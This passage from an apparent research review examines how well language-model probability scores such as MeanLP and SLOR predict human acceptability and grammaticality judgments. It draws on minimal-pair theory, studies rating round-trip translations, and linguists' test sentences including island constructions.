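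| Correct sentence | Log-probability | With an agreement error | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | −14 | The dog bark | −21.6 |
| The abbot yodels | −24 | The abbot yodel | −31.6 |
| The quetzal abdicates | −34 | The quetzal abdicate | −41.6 |

The correct sentence scores higher in every pair. But when all six sentences are ranked together, correct and incorrect ones alternate, much as Chomsky predicted, so even the best threshold classifies only four correctly.

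The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, measures how well a score separates two pooled groups. The curve plots the share of good sentences accepted against the share of bad ones accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table, "The dog barks" scores higher than all three bad sentences, "The abbot yodels" scores higher than two and "The quetzal abdicates" scores higher than one, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

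A good sentence scores higher than a bad one when the log-probability of its message minus that of the bad sentence's message is greater than log ε − log K, which is −7.6 here. In a pool of minimal pairs, the good and bad sentences express the same messages, so the AUC must be above 0.5, but it falls as the messages' log-probabilities vary more. If these are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the AUC is about 0.96, and with a standard deviation of 10 it is about 0.70. When the good and bad sentences come from different sources, the AUC can fall below 0.5 if the bad sentences express more probable messages.

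In theory, normalising can help because subtracting the unigram log-probability from the log-probability removes some of the variation between messages, provided that the two are well correlated and the unigram values are not too widely spread. For example, if their correlation is 0.8 and the standard deviations are 10 for the log-probability and 12 for the unigram log-probability, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.2, and the AUC in the example rises from 0.70 to 0.77. Hu and colleagues could not carry out a similar analysis for MeanLP or SLOR.

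The model also explains why language models write almost entirely grammatical text even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Errors account for only a small fraction ε of the total probability, so a randomly generated sentence is nearly always grammatical. But the correct wording of an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical wording of a common one.

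### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires each message to have exactly one correct wording and each grammatical string to express only one message, but real language has synonymous and ambiguous sentences. Hu and colleagues deal with this by including the choice of wording in the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages.

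It also assumes that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message. Hu and colleagues note a likely exception in sentences with several nested clauses, where people probably make more mistakes. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give a more ordinary exception, "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb, so it should lower the sentence's probability much less than the same mistake in "The key are on the table".

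The remaining assumptions concern a sentence's neighbours. A grammatical string must not be close to much more probable messages that could turn into it through errors. Messages several errors away must not be probable enough to outweigh the closer ones. And A must be about the same from one pair to the next. The moon example shows how these assumptions can fail. "The moons emerges" is one change away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", so most of its probability may come from the much more common message about one moon. If that message is common enough, the ungrammatical string can be more probable than "The moons emerge", although they differ by only one error.

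Finally, applying the argument to a language model assumes the model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution of real text. Hu and colleagues think this is plausible for moderately large models trained on internet text.

### Testing the predictions

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. For English, they used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. For Chinese, they used a GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Chinese. None of the models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

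If the message largely determines the probability of both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence in a pair, their log-probabilities should rise and fall together across pairs. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in both languages and all four models they tested. If grammaticality alone determined probability, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero and there would be no such correlation.

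The correlation should be weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues measured this difference with a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between the lists, and the correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

**Differences in human ratings.** Hu and colleagues assume that an acceptability rating depends on how plausible the message is and how badly the wording expresses it:

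acceptability ≈ w₁ × log P(m) + w₂ × (cost of errors)

The message term cancels within a pair, so the difference between the two sentences' ratings should follow the difference between their log-probabilities. These differences can correlate across pairs only if some errors lower log-probability more than others, because otherwise the log-probability difference would be the same for every pair.

The English ratings came from 1,883 pairs of linguists' examples and the Chinese ones from 213 pairs in a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues discarded the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, because some paired sentences had little in common, such as one about apples falling to a lower deck and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

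Differences in log-probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs matched less closely in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because the Chinese pairs varied less in how well they matched, because the model used to compare meanings was worse in Chinese, or because Chinese ratings reflect somewhat different factors. The Chinese test was also much smaller, with only 213 pairs before filtering.

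The formula for acceptability also shows why agreement within pairs does not guarantee a high correlation across all sentences. A sentence's log-probability gives equal weight to the message and the error, but people seem to care much less about how common a message is. If people gave the message a tenth of the weight they give the error (w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1), the six sentences in the table would have acceptabilities of −1.4, −2.4 and −3.4 for the correct versions and −9.0, −10.0 and −11.0 for the incorrect ones. Raw log-probability would match the direction and size of the difference in every pair, but its correlation with acceptability over all six sentences would be only 0.60.

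**Separation of pooled sentences.** To test the last prediction, Hu and colleagues ignored the pairing and pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of several English collections. They computed five scores: raw log-probability, MeanLP, SLOR, and two comparisons with random text, one in which all tokens are equally likely and one in which they are as frequent as in ordinary text. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 with either model. MeanLP and SLOR consistently did best, although they are the only two scores the theoretical analysis does not cover.

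The same models were right about 80 per cent of the time on the standard test, where a model only has to score the grammatical sentence in each pair higher. Both figures are the share of comparisons in which the grammatical sentence scores higher, so they are comparable, and the gap between pairs and pools is fairly modest for the best scores. The models could have failed on the other 20 per cent of pairs because the messages were poorly matched or because of gaps in what the models have learned, and the overall figure can't distinguish these causes.

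### Is it fair to compare sentences in pairs?

*Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) objects that the pairwise test holds models to a lower standard than people, who can judge a single sentence without seeing a better or worse version of it. The paper argues that if a model's probabilities are informative only when someone supplies a matching sentence, the model already differs from humans. It also treats grammaticality as a yes-or-no matter, so giving one sentence a higher probability than another does not show that a model has recognised either as ungrammatical.

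They argue that if probability indicates grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the best thresholds on total log-probability classified only 55 to 61 per cent of sentences correctly. The same researchers' *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) examined two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had scored at or near the maximum on pairs, and the best thresholds were right 60 and 58 per cent of the time. Averaging log-probability over words made the results slightly worse.

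Hu and colleagues accept that the distributions overlap, but deny that this shows a lack of grammatical knowledge. Their theory predicts poor separation even for a model that has learned the grammar well, because messages vary so much in probability. They also argue that a fair test has to suit what it is testing. Language models learn to predict text, and the probability of a text depends on its meaning as well as its grammar, so an experimenter has to hold the meaning constant to see the effect of grammar.

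Leivada and her co-authors anticipated this argument. In their view, the need for such controls only confirms that raw probability isn't tied to grammaticality. They also suggest that models may prefer well-formed sentences simply because they are more common in the training text. In the message-and-error model, well-formed sentences are more common because speakers mostly follow the grammar, so this is not a rival explanation.

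Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested this objection further in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is less frequent but normal, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is a strange thing to crave, and "cold laptops" makes no sense as a drink. They measured how much each change lowered the sentence's log-probability in eight models.

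All eight models penalised the ungrammatical version more than "cold beer". But in seven of them this penalty did not differ significantly from the penalty for "cold tears", and the eighth penalised "cold tears" more. The nonsensical version had the largest penalty in every model. Leivada and colleagues compare the pairwise test to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a questionnaire on life satisfaction. If one person in a pair is known to have the disorder, the lower score is probably theirs, but a low score alone does not show that someone has the disorder.

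The study used only one type of grammatical error, putting the adjective after the noun. That order is normal in Spanish, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned it from other languages, which could make the penalty smaller. The results also fit the message-and-error model, because replacing "water" with "laptops" changes the message to a very improbable one. The results show that a drop in probability is not enough to identify its cause, which Hu and colleagues also accept, but they do not show that pairs with the same meaning are uninformative.

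For predicting acceptability ratings, the practicality of the pairwise test matters more than its fairness. People would also give "a glass of cold laptops" a low rating, so a score that penalises it is not necessarily wrong. The practical problem is that an engineer filtering machine-written sentences has no matching sentence to compare each one with, and must rely on the less reliable comparison across different messages.

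### Looking inside the model

A model may still contain information about whether a single sentence is grammatical even if its probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Wang and colleagues looked for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They damaged 50,000 sentences from news text and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in each one. They trained the probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions, using the activations at the last token.

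The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than MeanLP did on three English test collections not used in its training. It was worse than MeanLP at separating plausible from implausible sentences, which suggests that the probe responds less to the message. A probe trained only on English also outperformed MeanLP on single sentences in several other languages. For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the AUC on Swedish sentences was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for MeanLP. On Russian sentences, MeanLP's AUC was below 0.5 for all four models tested, which the theory allows when the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences express different messages. But MeanLP beat the probe on Dutch minimal pairs for every model.

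Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether such a probe merely detects probability. They used an even simpler probe, which measures how far a sentence's activations lie along the line between the average grammatical and the average ungrammatical sentence. In one experiment they trained it on misleading examples, with grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. This lowered its accuracy on other sentences by at most 3.2 percentage points across 25 models.

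On minimal pairs, probability picked the grammatical sentence more often than the probe in small models, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In larger models the probe caught up and sometimes did better, by up to 6.9 points. A probe will not necessarily predict acceptability ratings better, though. The test collections in both studies label sentences only as good or bad, whereas raters give graded answers that also depend on plausibility, which these probes largely ignore.

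## Correlation with crowd ratings of machine-translated sentences

Most of the evidence for the proxy comes from studies that correlate a language model's scores with crowd ratings of round-trip translations, which are sentences machine-translated into another language and back.

In their 2016 study, Lau and colleagues used machine translation to introduce errors into sentences because it produces errors of many kinds and degrees that the experimenters do not control. In earlier work they had swapped and replaced words themselves, but they saw no unbiased way to choose which words to change. They thought essays by language learners contained real errors, but too narrow a range of them.

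### N-gram and recurrent models

For the 2016 study, Lau and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 600 sentences from the British National Corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back into English. They kept 500 originals and 500 back-translations from each language, all 8 to 25 words long. They built four more sets from Wikipedia, with 2,500 sentences in English and 500 each in German, Spanish and Russian.

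They trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words each. The simplest were n-gram models, which use counts of word sequences in the training text to predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words (three for a 4-gram model). The most powerful was a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state after every word and can carry information from the start of the sentence. The table gives Pearson correlations with the mean ratings, with the single-rater human ceiling in the last column.

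| Sentence set | 4-gram, SLOR | Recurrent, raw log-probability | Recurrent, MeanLP | Recurrent, SLOR | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

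The recurrent network did best on every set. Its result on the British National Corpus, 0.53, is the one Lappin gives in his 2026 overview, but is the lowest of the five. SLOR fell short of the ceiling by 0.05 for Russian to 0.17 for English Wikipedia. The frequency correction helped these models considerably, since SLOR beat MeanLP by 0.06 to 0.16.

Lau and colleagues also tested models that sort words into hidden classes and predict each word from them. Adding a record of the text's topic to such a model lowered its SLOR correlation from 0.45 to 0.33 on the British National Corpus and from 0.46 to 0.44 on English Wikipedia. Outside English, the 4-gram model did about as well as the class-based models or better.

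The ratings also support correcting for length, since sentence length and mean rating on the four-point scale had a correlation of only −0.13 across the British National Corpus set. The correlation was stronger (−0.28) for sentences translated into Japanese and back, which Lau and colleagues attribute to the program translating long Japanese sentences badly.

### Models that use the words on both sides

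In 2020 Lau and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They took 50 sentences from English Wikipedia and translated each into Czech, Spanish, German and French and back into English with Moses, an older program that translates using phrase statistics. Including the originals, they had 250 sentences. They recruited 20 people per batch of ten to rate each sentence as bad, not very good, mostly good or good. The results below are for sentences given to both the raters and the models without surrounding context.

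| Model | Words used for each prediction | Raw log-probability | MeanLP | PenLP | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | preceding | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| TDLM (recurrent, with topics) | preceding | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | preceding | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| XLNet | preceding | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| XLNet | both sides | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
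| BERT, trained on text with capitals | both sides | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| BERT, trained on lower-case text | both sides | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The two XLNet rows give the cleanest comparison because they come from a single trained model scored in two ways. Using context on both sides of each word raised its PenLP correlation from 0.51 to 0.66. Lau and colleagues suggest that two-sided context suits the task because the raters saw the whole sentence and could reread it. They propose testing this by showing people one word at a time.

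The best correlation was 0.70 when the model received only the sentence. Lappin gives a range of 0.70 to 0.74 for this study, but the values above 0.70 all come from tests in which the model also received a preceding passage.

GPT-2 had over four times as many parameters as TDLM and about 200 times as much training text, but TDLM's best correlation was higher. Lau and colleagues tentatively concluded that a model's design matters more than its size. However, the two small models had trained on lower-case Wikipedia text, which closely matched the lower-case sentences Moses produced. Such a match can matter, as the lower-case version of BERT scored 0.07 higher with PenLP than the cased version.

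### The simulated human

Lau and colleagues describe BERT's correlation of 0.70 as human-level performance. They simulated the human by drawing single ratings at random, as in 2016, which gave a correlation of 0.75. Correlating the means of two random halves of the raters gave 0.92.

Averaging accounts for the whole gap between these two ceilings. If two single raters have a correlation of c, and their errors are independent, the means of two groups of k raters should have a correlation of

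R(k) = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

After Lau and colleagues cleaned the data, each sentence had about 16 ratings, so each half contained about eight. Setting R(8) to 0.92 gives c = 0.59. The correlation between one rater and the mean of the other 15 should then be √(0.59 × 0.96) = 0.75, which matches the simulation. By the same reasoning, a model that perfectly predicted the mean rating of a very large group would correlate at about 0.98 with the mean rating of 16 people.

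A model with a correlation of 0.70 therefore does nearly as well as one person, but falls well short of the highest correlation the ratings would allow. It accounts for about half the variance in the mean ratings (0.70² = 0.49).

The comparison also depends on how the data were cleaned. Lau and colleagues deleted every rating more than two standard deviations from its sentence's mean, about 4 per cent of ratings over the whole study. They acknowledge that this overstates how much people agreed. With the deleted ratings restored, the simulated individual's correlation falls to 0.66 and the correlation between halves to 0.88, while the models' correlations hardly change. BERT is thus slightly better than the simulated individual with those ratings included and slightly worse without them.

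### Machine-shortened text and learners' essays

Two studies tested the proxy on text closer to practical uses. Kann and colleagues used sentences produced by programs that shorten news, letters, journals and non-fiction. One of these sentences was "Even $15 was The HSUS."

The usual automatic measures for such programs count how many words or word sequences an output shares with human-written versions. The best of these, ROUGE-L, had a correlation of 0.429 with the fluency ratings with three to five human versions, and 0.406 with one. SLOR reached 0.454 without any. Its recurrent network was trained only on news but performed similarly on the other kinds of text.

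None of these correlations is high, but the ratings were noisy. Each output had only three to five ratings, and agreement between raters was 0.337, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Jing, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, tested 744 sentences from essays that learners of English had written for a proficiency test. Five crowd raters had scored each sentence from 1 (incomprehensible) to 4 (perfect), and a linguist had also rated it. The linguist and the crowd could disagree widely. For example, the linguist gave "For not use car" a 1, while the crowd raters gave it only 3s and 4s.

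Many learner errors are spelling mistakes, so Jing and colleagues added a penalty for them:

score = S^(m + α) − Pᵤ

Here S is the model's log-probability for the spell-checked sentence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, m is the number of misspelled words in the original, α is an adjustable number, and Pᵤ is the sentence's unigram probability. Because S is at most 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. With the chosen value of α = 1.3, an S of 0.5 becomes 0.41 if no words are misspelled and 0.10 if two are.

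| Score | 4-gram model | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the spell-checked sentence | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| With the misspelling penalty | 0.465 | 0.461 |
| With the misspelling penalty and frequency correction | 0.528 | 0.527 |

The two models performed almost identically at every stage, and the misspelling count made far more difference than the choice of model. Both models correlated better with the mean rating than individual crowd raters did (0.440 to 0.485), but not better than the linguist (0.753). The linguist's figure may be too high, because crowd raters had to pass a screening for agreement with the linguist. The models' figures may also be too high, since the best correlation on 747 other sentences from the same collection was 0.467.

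Dividing by sentence length, which had helped on translated sentences, lowered the 4-gram model's correlation to 0.469. Jing and colleagues suggest that the right length correction depends on the kind of text. If so, MORCELA's fitted values may not carry over from one collection to another.

Even without a language model, they came close, reaching 0.494 by combining word order and the misspelling count with a measure of how well each word's meaning fits the rest of the sentence. They conclude that simple statistics may explain much of how people judge acceptability. But the neural models they compared were all small recurrent ones, so the tie is weak evidence about current models.

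This also fits the 2016 study, where a 4-gram model gave the best correlation (0.498) on sentences from the same essay collection, and n-gram models beat the recurrent network on short textbook examples. The more complex models did better mainly on the translated sentences, which are longer and have more varied faults.

### Recent sentences and larger models

The 2016 and 2020 test sets have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them, which could inflate the correlation. A model trained on an original sentence will give it an unusually high probability, but it will not have been trained on the garbled versions, so the gap between their probabilities widens for reasons unrelated to acceptability.

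Jang and colleagues therefore collected 75 new English sentences of 25 to 40 words from news sites, books and Wikipedia. The news and book sentences were all from 2025, while the Wikipedia sentences were hard to date. The models they tested came out no later than early 2025. The team translated each sentence into Czech, French and German separately and back into English, which gave 225 altered sentences. They again used Moses, because current translation systems mostly produce fluent text. One news sentence began "But the answer seems to be no" and came back as "But the reply does not seem".

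Jang and colleagues showed some participants an image before each sentence and others no image. They recruited 20 to 25 native speakers for each batch of sentences in each condition, and dropped the 10 per cent who failed quality checks. Each participant rated 20 sentences, five of them originals, on the four-point scale. Without images, the originals averaged 3.54 and the altered sentences 1.96.

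They computed MeanLP with five open models that accept both text and images. These are the Spearman correlations with the mean human ratings when there was no image:

| Model | Correlation of MeanLP with ratings |
|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1 billion parameters | 0.72 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.79 |
| llava-1.5, 7 billion | 0.74 |

These models predict each token only from the tokens before it, yet they match or beat BERT's correlation of 0.70. A left-to-right model can therefore make up for any advantage BERT had from using the tokens on both sides of a gap. The larger model did better in the Qwen pair but not in the InternVL pair.

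Jang and colleagues also tried the other linking functions from the 2020 study and decided they were unnecessary, since MeanLP already did well. This fits Tjuatja and colleagues' finding that larger models need less frequency correction. But the design also helps MeanLP. The originals are similar in length, and each appears with three versions on the same subject, so length and word frequency vary less than in a collection of unrelated sentences. MeanLP may not be enough for scoring a mixture of headlines and long legal clauses.

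The models have probably improved, but the rise from 0.53 to 0.70 to 0.79 does not show how much, because each figure comes from different sentences, a different linking function and, in the last case, a different correlation coefficient. Jang and colleagues also give no human ceiling. The closest available comparison is the simulated individual's 0.75 from 2020. Qwen's 0.79 is higher, but the raters and sentences were different.

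*FreqBLiMP* (2026), a study of sentence pairs with controlled word frequency, found that training models to follow instructions makes their log-probabilities less sensitive to grammaticality, and attributes this partly to a preference for dialogue-style text. A newer model therefore does not necessarily give better scores.

### How much of the correlation comes from telling originals from translations

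All of these translation studies pool near-perfect originals with damaged versions. A score can therefore do well just by separating the two groups, even if it ranks the sentences within each group poorly.

The size of this effect can be estimated for Jang and colleagues' set, where a quarter of the sentences are originals. Suppose that people rate every original above every altered sentence, and that MeanLP also puts all the originals first. If p and q are the shares of the two groups and w is the rank correlation within each, the pooled Spearman correlation is

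ρ = 3pq + (p³ + q³)w = 0.56 + 0.44w

If the within-group correlation w is 0, so that the model orders sentences at random within each group, the pooled correlation is still 0.56. A pooled correlation of 0.70 requires a w of only 0.31, and 0.79 requires 0.52. In reality, some altered sentences read well and the groups overlap, so the true values of w are probably higher than these, but they could still be well below the pooled correlations.

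The quality checks widen the gap between the groups a little. Jang and colleagues excluded participants who rated originals as unnatural more than 40 per cent of the time, and the 2016 study had a similar rule. These rules remove careless raters, but also any careful ones who find the originals unnatural.

Neither study gives separate correlations for originals and translations. The nearest evidence is from Kann and colleagues, who calculated correlations for each of the four sentence-shortening programs and for all the outputs together.

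| Program | Outputs | Mean fluency (1–3) | MeanLP | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILP | 679 | 2.22 | 0.311 | 0.363 |
| SEQ2SEQ | 767 | 1.51 | 0.128 | 0.257 |
| T3 | 747 | 1.40 | 0.342 | 0.343 |
| NAMAS | 762 | 1.30 | 0.270 | 0.340 |
| All outputs | 2,955 | 1.59 | 0.403 | 0.454 |

Both scores correlated less with human ratings within every program than over the whole pool. Kann and colleagues explain that outputs from one program are of similar quality, which leaves less variation for any score to predict. The drop still matters to anyone choosing the best of several outputs from the same program, and for SEQ2SEQ, MeanLP was almost useless for this.

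Correlations are also low when the sentences are all well formed. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tested recent models, including the open-weight OLMo-3-7B, on generic sentences, which make general statements about a kind of thing (for example, "Tigers have stripes"). SLOR's correlation with human acceptability was 0.29 to 0.43, lower than that of the models' own answers. These sentences contain few grammatical errors for SLOR to detect, and people's reactions to them depend on other factors, such as how many members of the kind have the property.

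### What translation errors can't show

The translation program also determines which errors appear in the sentences the models score. Moses and similar programs contain their own language model, and Lau and colleagues considered whether this could bias the 2016 results. They replied that they were predicting people's ratings, which do not come from a language model, rather than the program's output.

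That answers the circularity objection, but the translation program could still make the test easier or harder. Jing and colleagues suspect that machine translations are easier for language models than learners' writing, which may be more varied. On the other hand, a program that tends to produce common word sequences may make errors that n-gram models detect poorly. This could explain why n-gram models did worse than the recurrent network on translations but matched it on essays.

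These kinds of errors are also becoming less common. Jang and colleagues had to use Moses, an outdated translation program, to get enough bad sentences, while an engineer today is more likely to be filtering fluent text with an occasional odd phrase. A high correlation on Moses output is weak evidence that MeanLP can rank such text.

Finally, a translated sentence usually has several faults at once. One of Jang and colleagues' original sentences describes a piece of felt that will be "spliced, unfurled and dangled from the ceiling like a canopy". The translated version ends "spliced were put forward and believe that the upper ceiling as a canopy". The verbs have no sensible subject, a clause lacks its verb, and the felt is no longer mentioned, so the meaning has changed too. People gave the translated sentences low ratings on average, and the models gave them low scores, but the ratings and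 scores may reflect different faults. A model sensitive only to unlikely word combinations, and not to agreement errors, could still rank this sentence where people do.

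## Tests on sentences built by linguists

Linguists, unlike translation programs, can put a single fault in a sentence, so they know why its rating or score drops. On such sentences, scores agree with ratings much better for some constructions than for others. In a few constructions, people accept sentences that the grammar rules out.

### Syntax examples in place of translation errors

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, questioned the test sentences and the measure of success in the 2016 study by Lau and colleagues. The sentences were random corpus sentences with translation errors, and success was measured by correlation with graded ratings. Sprouse and colleagues wanted a fairer comparison with existing theories of grammar, which try to explain particular contrasts, such as the one between "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to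 win". A garbled translation rarely isolates a single contrast.

Sprouse and colleagues (2018) trained two of the 2016 models on the British National Corpus, a trigram model (which predicts each word from the previous two) and the recurrent network. They used SLOR to score 150 pairs of sentences from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, the examples from a syntax textbook by David Adger, and all 120 orderings of Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The recurrent network's scores had Pearson correlations with mean ratings of 0.36 for the journal pairs, 0.55 for the textbook and 0.44 for the reordered sentence. The correlation had been 0.53 on translations of sentences from the British National Corpus.

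Sprouse and colleagues then judged the models by three standards.

| Standard | Result for the probabilistic models |
|---|---|
| Share of the gradience in ratings explained | gain of 13 to 31 per cent |
| Coverage when acceptability is a yes-or-no matter | loss of 43 to 49 per cent |
| Phenomena established by the logic of a syntax experiment | loss of 12 to 35 per cent |

The first row gives roughly the range of squared correlations (0.36² = 0.13 and 0.55² = 0.30). In the last row, a phenomenon is a difference between sentences that vary only in the property under study. Sprouse and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers these models as alternatives to existing syntactic theories must accept the trade-off or change the models.

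One answer from supporters of the probabilistic approach is that people also give textbook examples graded ratings, which a yes-or-no standard ignores. In a 2014 study, Lau and colleagues found the same graded pattern when a crowd rated 100 randomly selected textbook sentences.

The theory of Hu and colleagues also predicts the pattern of losses, since it implies that probabilities separate matched sentences better than pooled ones. The loss was larger when the models had to sort sentences into two classes than when they had to reproduce experimental contrasts. Syntactic theories also have an advantage on examples that syntacticians wrote to support them.

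Both models were weak by later standards. The largest Pythia model reached 0.66 with MORCELA on sentences from the same journal, although Tjuatja and colleagues had first removed pairs that differed in plausibility.

### Eight sentences with the same structure

Researchers have used the same journal and textbook examples to test whether language models learn grammar as children do. Some argue that a model is a good stand-in for human knowledge of language if it does well on grammar tests after training on no more words than a child hears. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, reply that this follows only if a model cannot pass the tests in a way that humans would not.

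*BLiMP* (2019), the standard collection of English minimal pairs, has 1,000 template-generated pairs for each of 67 constructions. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found many ways to choose the right sentence without judging it as a person would. They wrote a simple rule for each construction, such as checking whether a certain word appears or what stands at a certain position. The rules chose the right sentence in 84 per cent of pairs, while individual people agreed with the labels 88.6 per cent of the time. On Zorro, a similar collection with a child's vocabulary, the rules scored 94 per cent. For one Zorro construction, it is enough to pick the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

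They recommend the journal and textbook examples instead, which consist of 519 sentence types with eight hand-written sentences each. People had rated them all by magnitude estimation, in which raters score each sentence relative to a reference sentence. The mean z-score is 1.45 for "John tried to win" and −0.87 for "John tried himself to win". But raters do not always perceive the contrast the linguist intended. The original article marked "Sarah accurately counted the change" as unacceptable, but its mean is 1.21, close to the 1.23 for "Sarah counted the change accurately".

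From these examples, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues formed 2,391 minimal pairs. The trigram model from the 2018 study, scored with SLOR, did about as well as BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to train on an amount of text comparable to a child's input. Since the trigram model looks back only two words, passing this test does not prove human-like knowledge.

They also measured how consistently people and models judge the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but contain different words. They converted all judgments to z-scores, took the standard deviation within each set of eight, and averaged it over the sets.

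| Judge | Average spread within a set |
|---|---|
| People | 0.288 |
| Trigram model, log-probability | 0.331 |
| BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia | 0.451 |
| RoBERTa trained on 10 million words | 0.518 |
| BERT, large version | 0.554 |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 0.599 |

The neural models' scores depended on the choice of words 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as people's ratings did. A linguist who tests a construction with a single example therefore learns less from a model's score than from a rating. Averaging the scores of eight examples would cut independent noise by a factor of nearly three.

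The two trigram rows are harder to interpret. SLOR should remove differences due to word frequency, yet it gave the largest spread. The z-scores may be part of the reason. Raw log-probability varies greatly with sentence length, and sentences of the same type have similar lengths, so differences between their scores are small relative to the spread of the whole collection. SLOR removes much of the variation due to length, so differences between individual words count for more.

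### Islands and repeated exposure

*Can Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio Predict Acceptability and Satiation?* (Lu, Merchan and colleagues, 2024) examines SLOR on particular constructions, especially islands. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot refer into. "What did John hear that Mary ate?" is fine, but "What did John hear the rumor that Mary ate?" is much worse, because the thing eaten belongs to a clause inside the noun phrase "the rumor that Mary ate".

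Lu and colleagues first computed SLOR with GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) for 19 types of sentence from earlier rating experiments, ranging from ordinary statements to islands and scrambled strings. SLOR explained 30 per cent of the variance in the ratings, close to the 32 per cent that the recurrent network had explained for English Wikipedia translations. This suggests that the proxy's success does not depend on translation errors. They chose GPT-2 Small partly because it predicts reading times better than its larger versions do. That may have been the wrong criterion for ratings, which larger models predict better in the study by Tjuatja and colleagues.

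They then turned to satiation, the rise in ratings for a bad sentence type after people have seen several examples of it. An earlier experiment had found satiation for three kinds of island:

- **Whether-island:** The question word refers into a clause that starts with "whether", as in "What does the tourist wonder whether the lion attacked?"
- **Subject island:** The question word refers into the subject of a clause, as in "What does the janitor think a bottle of can remove the stain?"
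- **Complex noun phrase island:** The question word refers into a clause inside a noun phrase, as in "Who does the king believe the claim that the prince envied?"

Ratings for the complex noun phrase islands rose more slowly than ratings for the other two, a difference that several studies have found.

To imitate exposure, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on a small amount of new text. For each kind of island, they used 45 sentences from the human experiment, 15 of them islands and the rest good and bad fillers. SLOR for new islands of the same kind nearly tripled. But it rose about as fast for complex noun phrase islands as for whether-islands, and faster than for subject islands, which differs from the order in humans.

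All the complex noun phrase islands contained the words "believe the claim that", so the model could have learned that phrase instead of the structure. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with varied wording. SLOR then only doubled, so the repeated words had contributed to the earlier result, but the order of the three kinds stayed the same.

In people, satiation also spreads to related structures. Rating subject islands makes whether-islands more acceptable, and vice versa, and both effects are larger than that of rating ordinary yes-or-no questions. The model only partly followed this pattern, since fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions such as "Does the teacher think that the boy found a box of diamonds?" raised SLOR for subject islands slightly more than fine-tuning on whether-islands did.

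These experiments test both the score and the use of fine-tuning to imitate exposure. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and there is no strong reason to expect this to resemble what happens to a person during a half-hour questionnaire. Lu and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the idea that ratings depend on how predictable a sentence is. The results do show that a score that agrees with first ratings will not necessarily change as ratings change.

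### Graded ratings for Dutch

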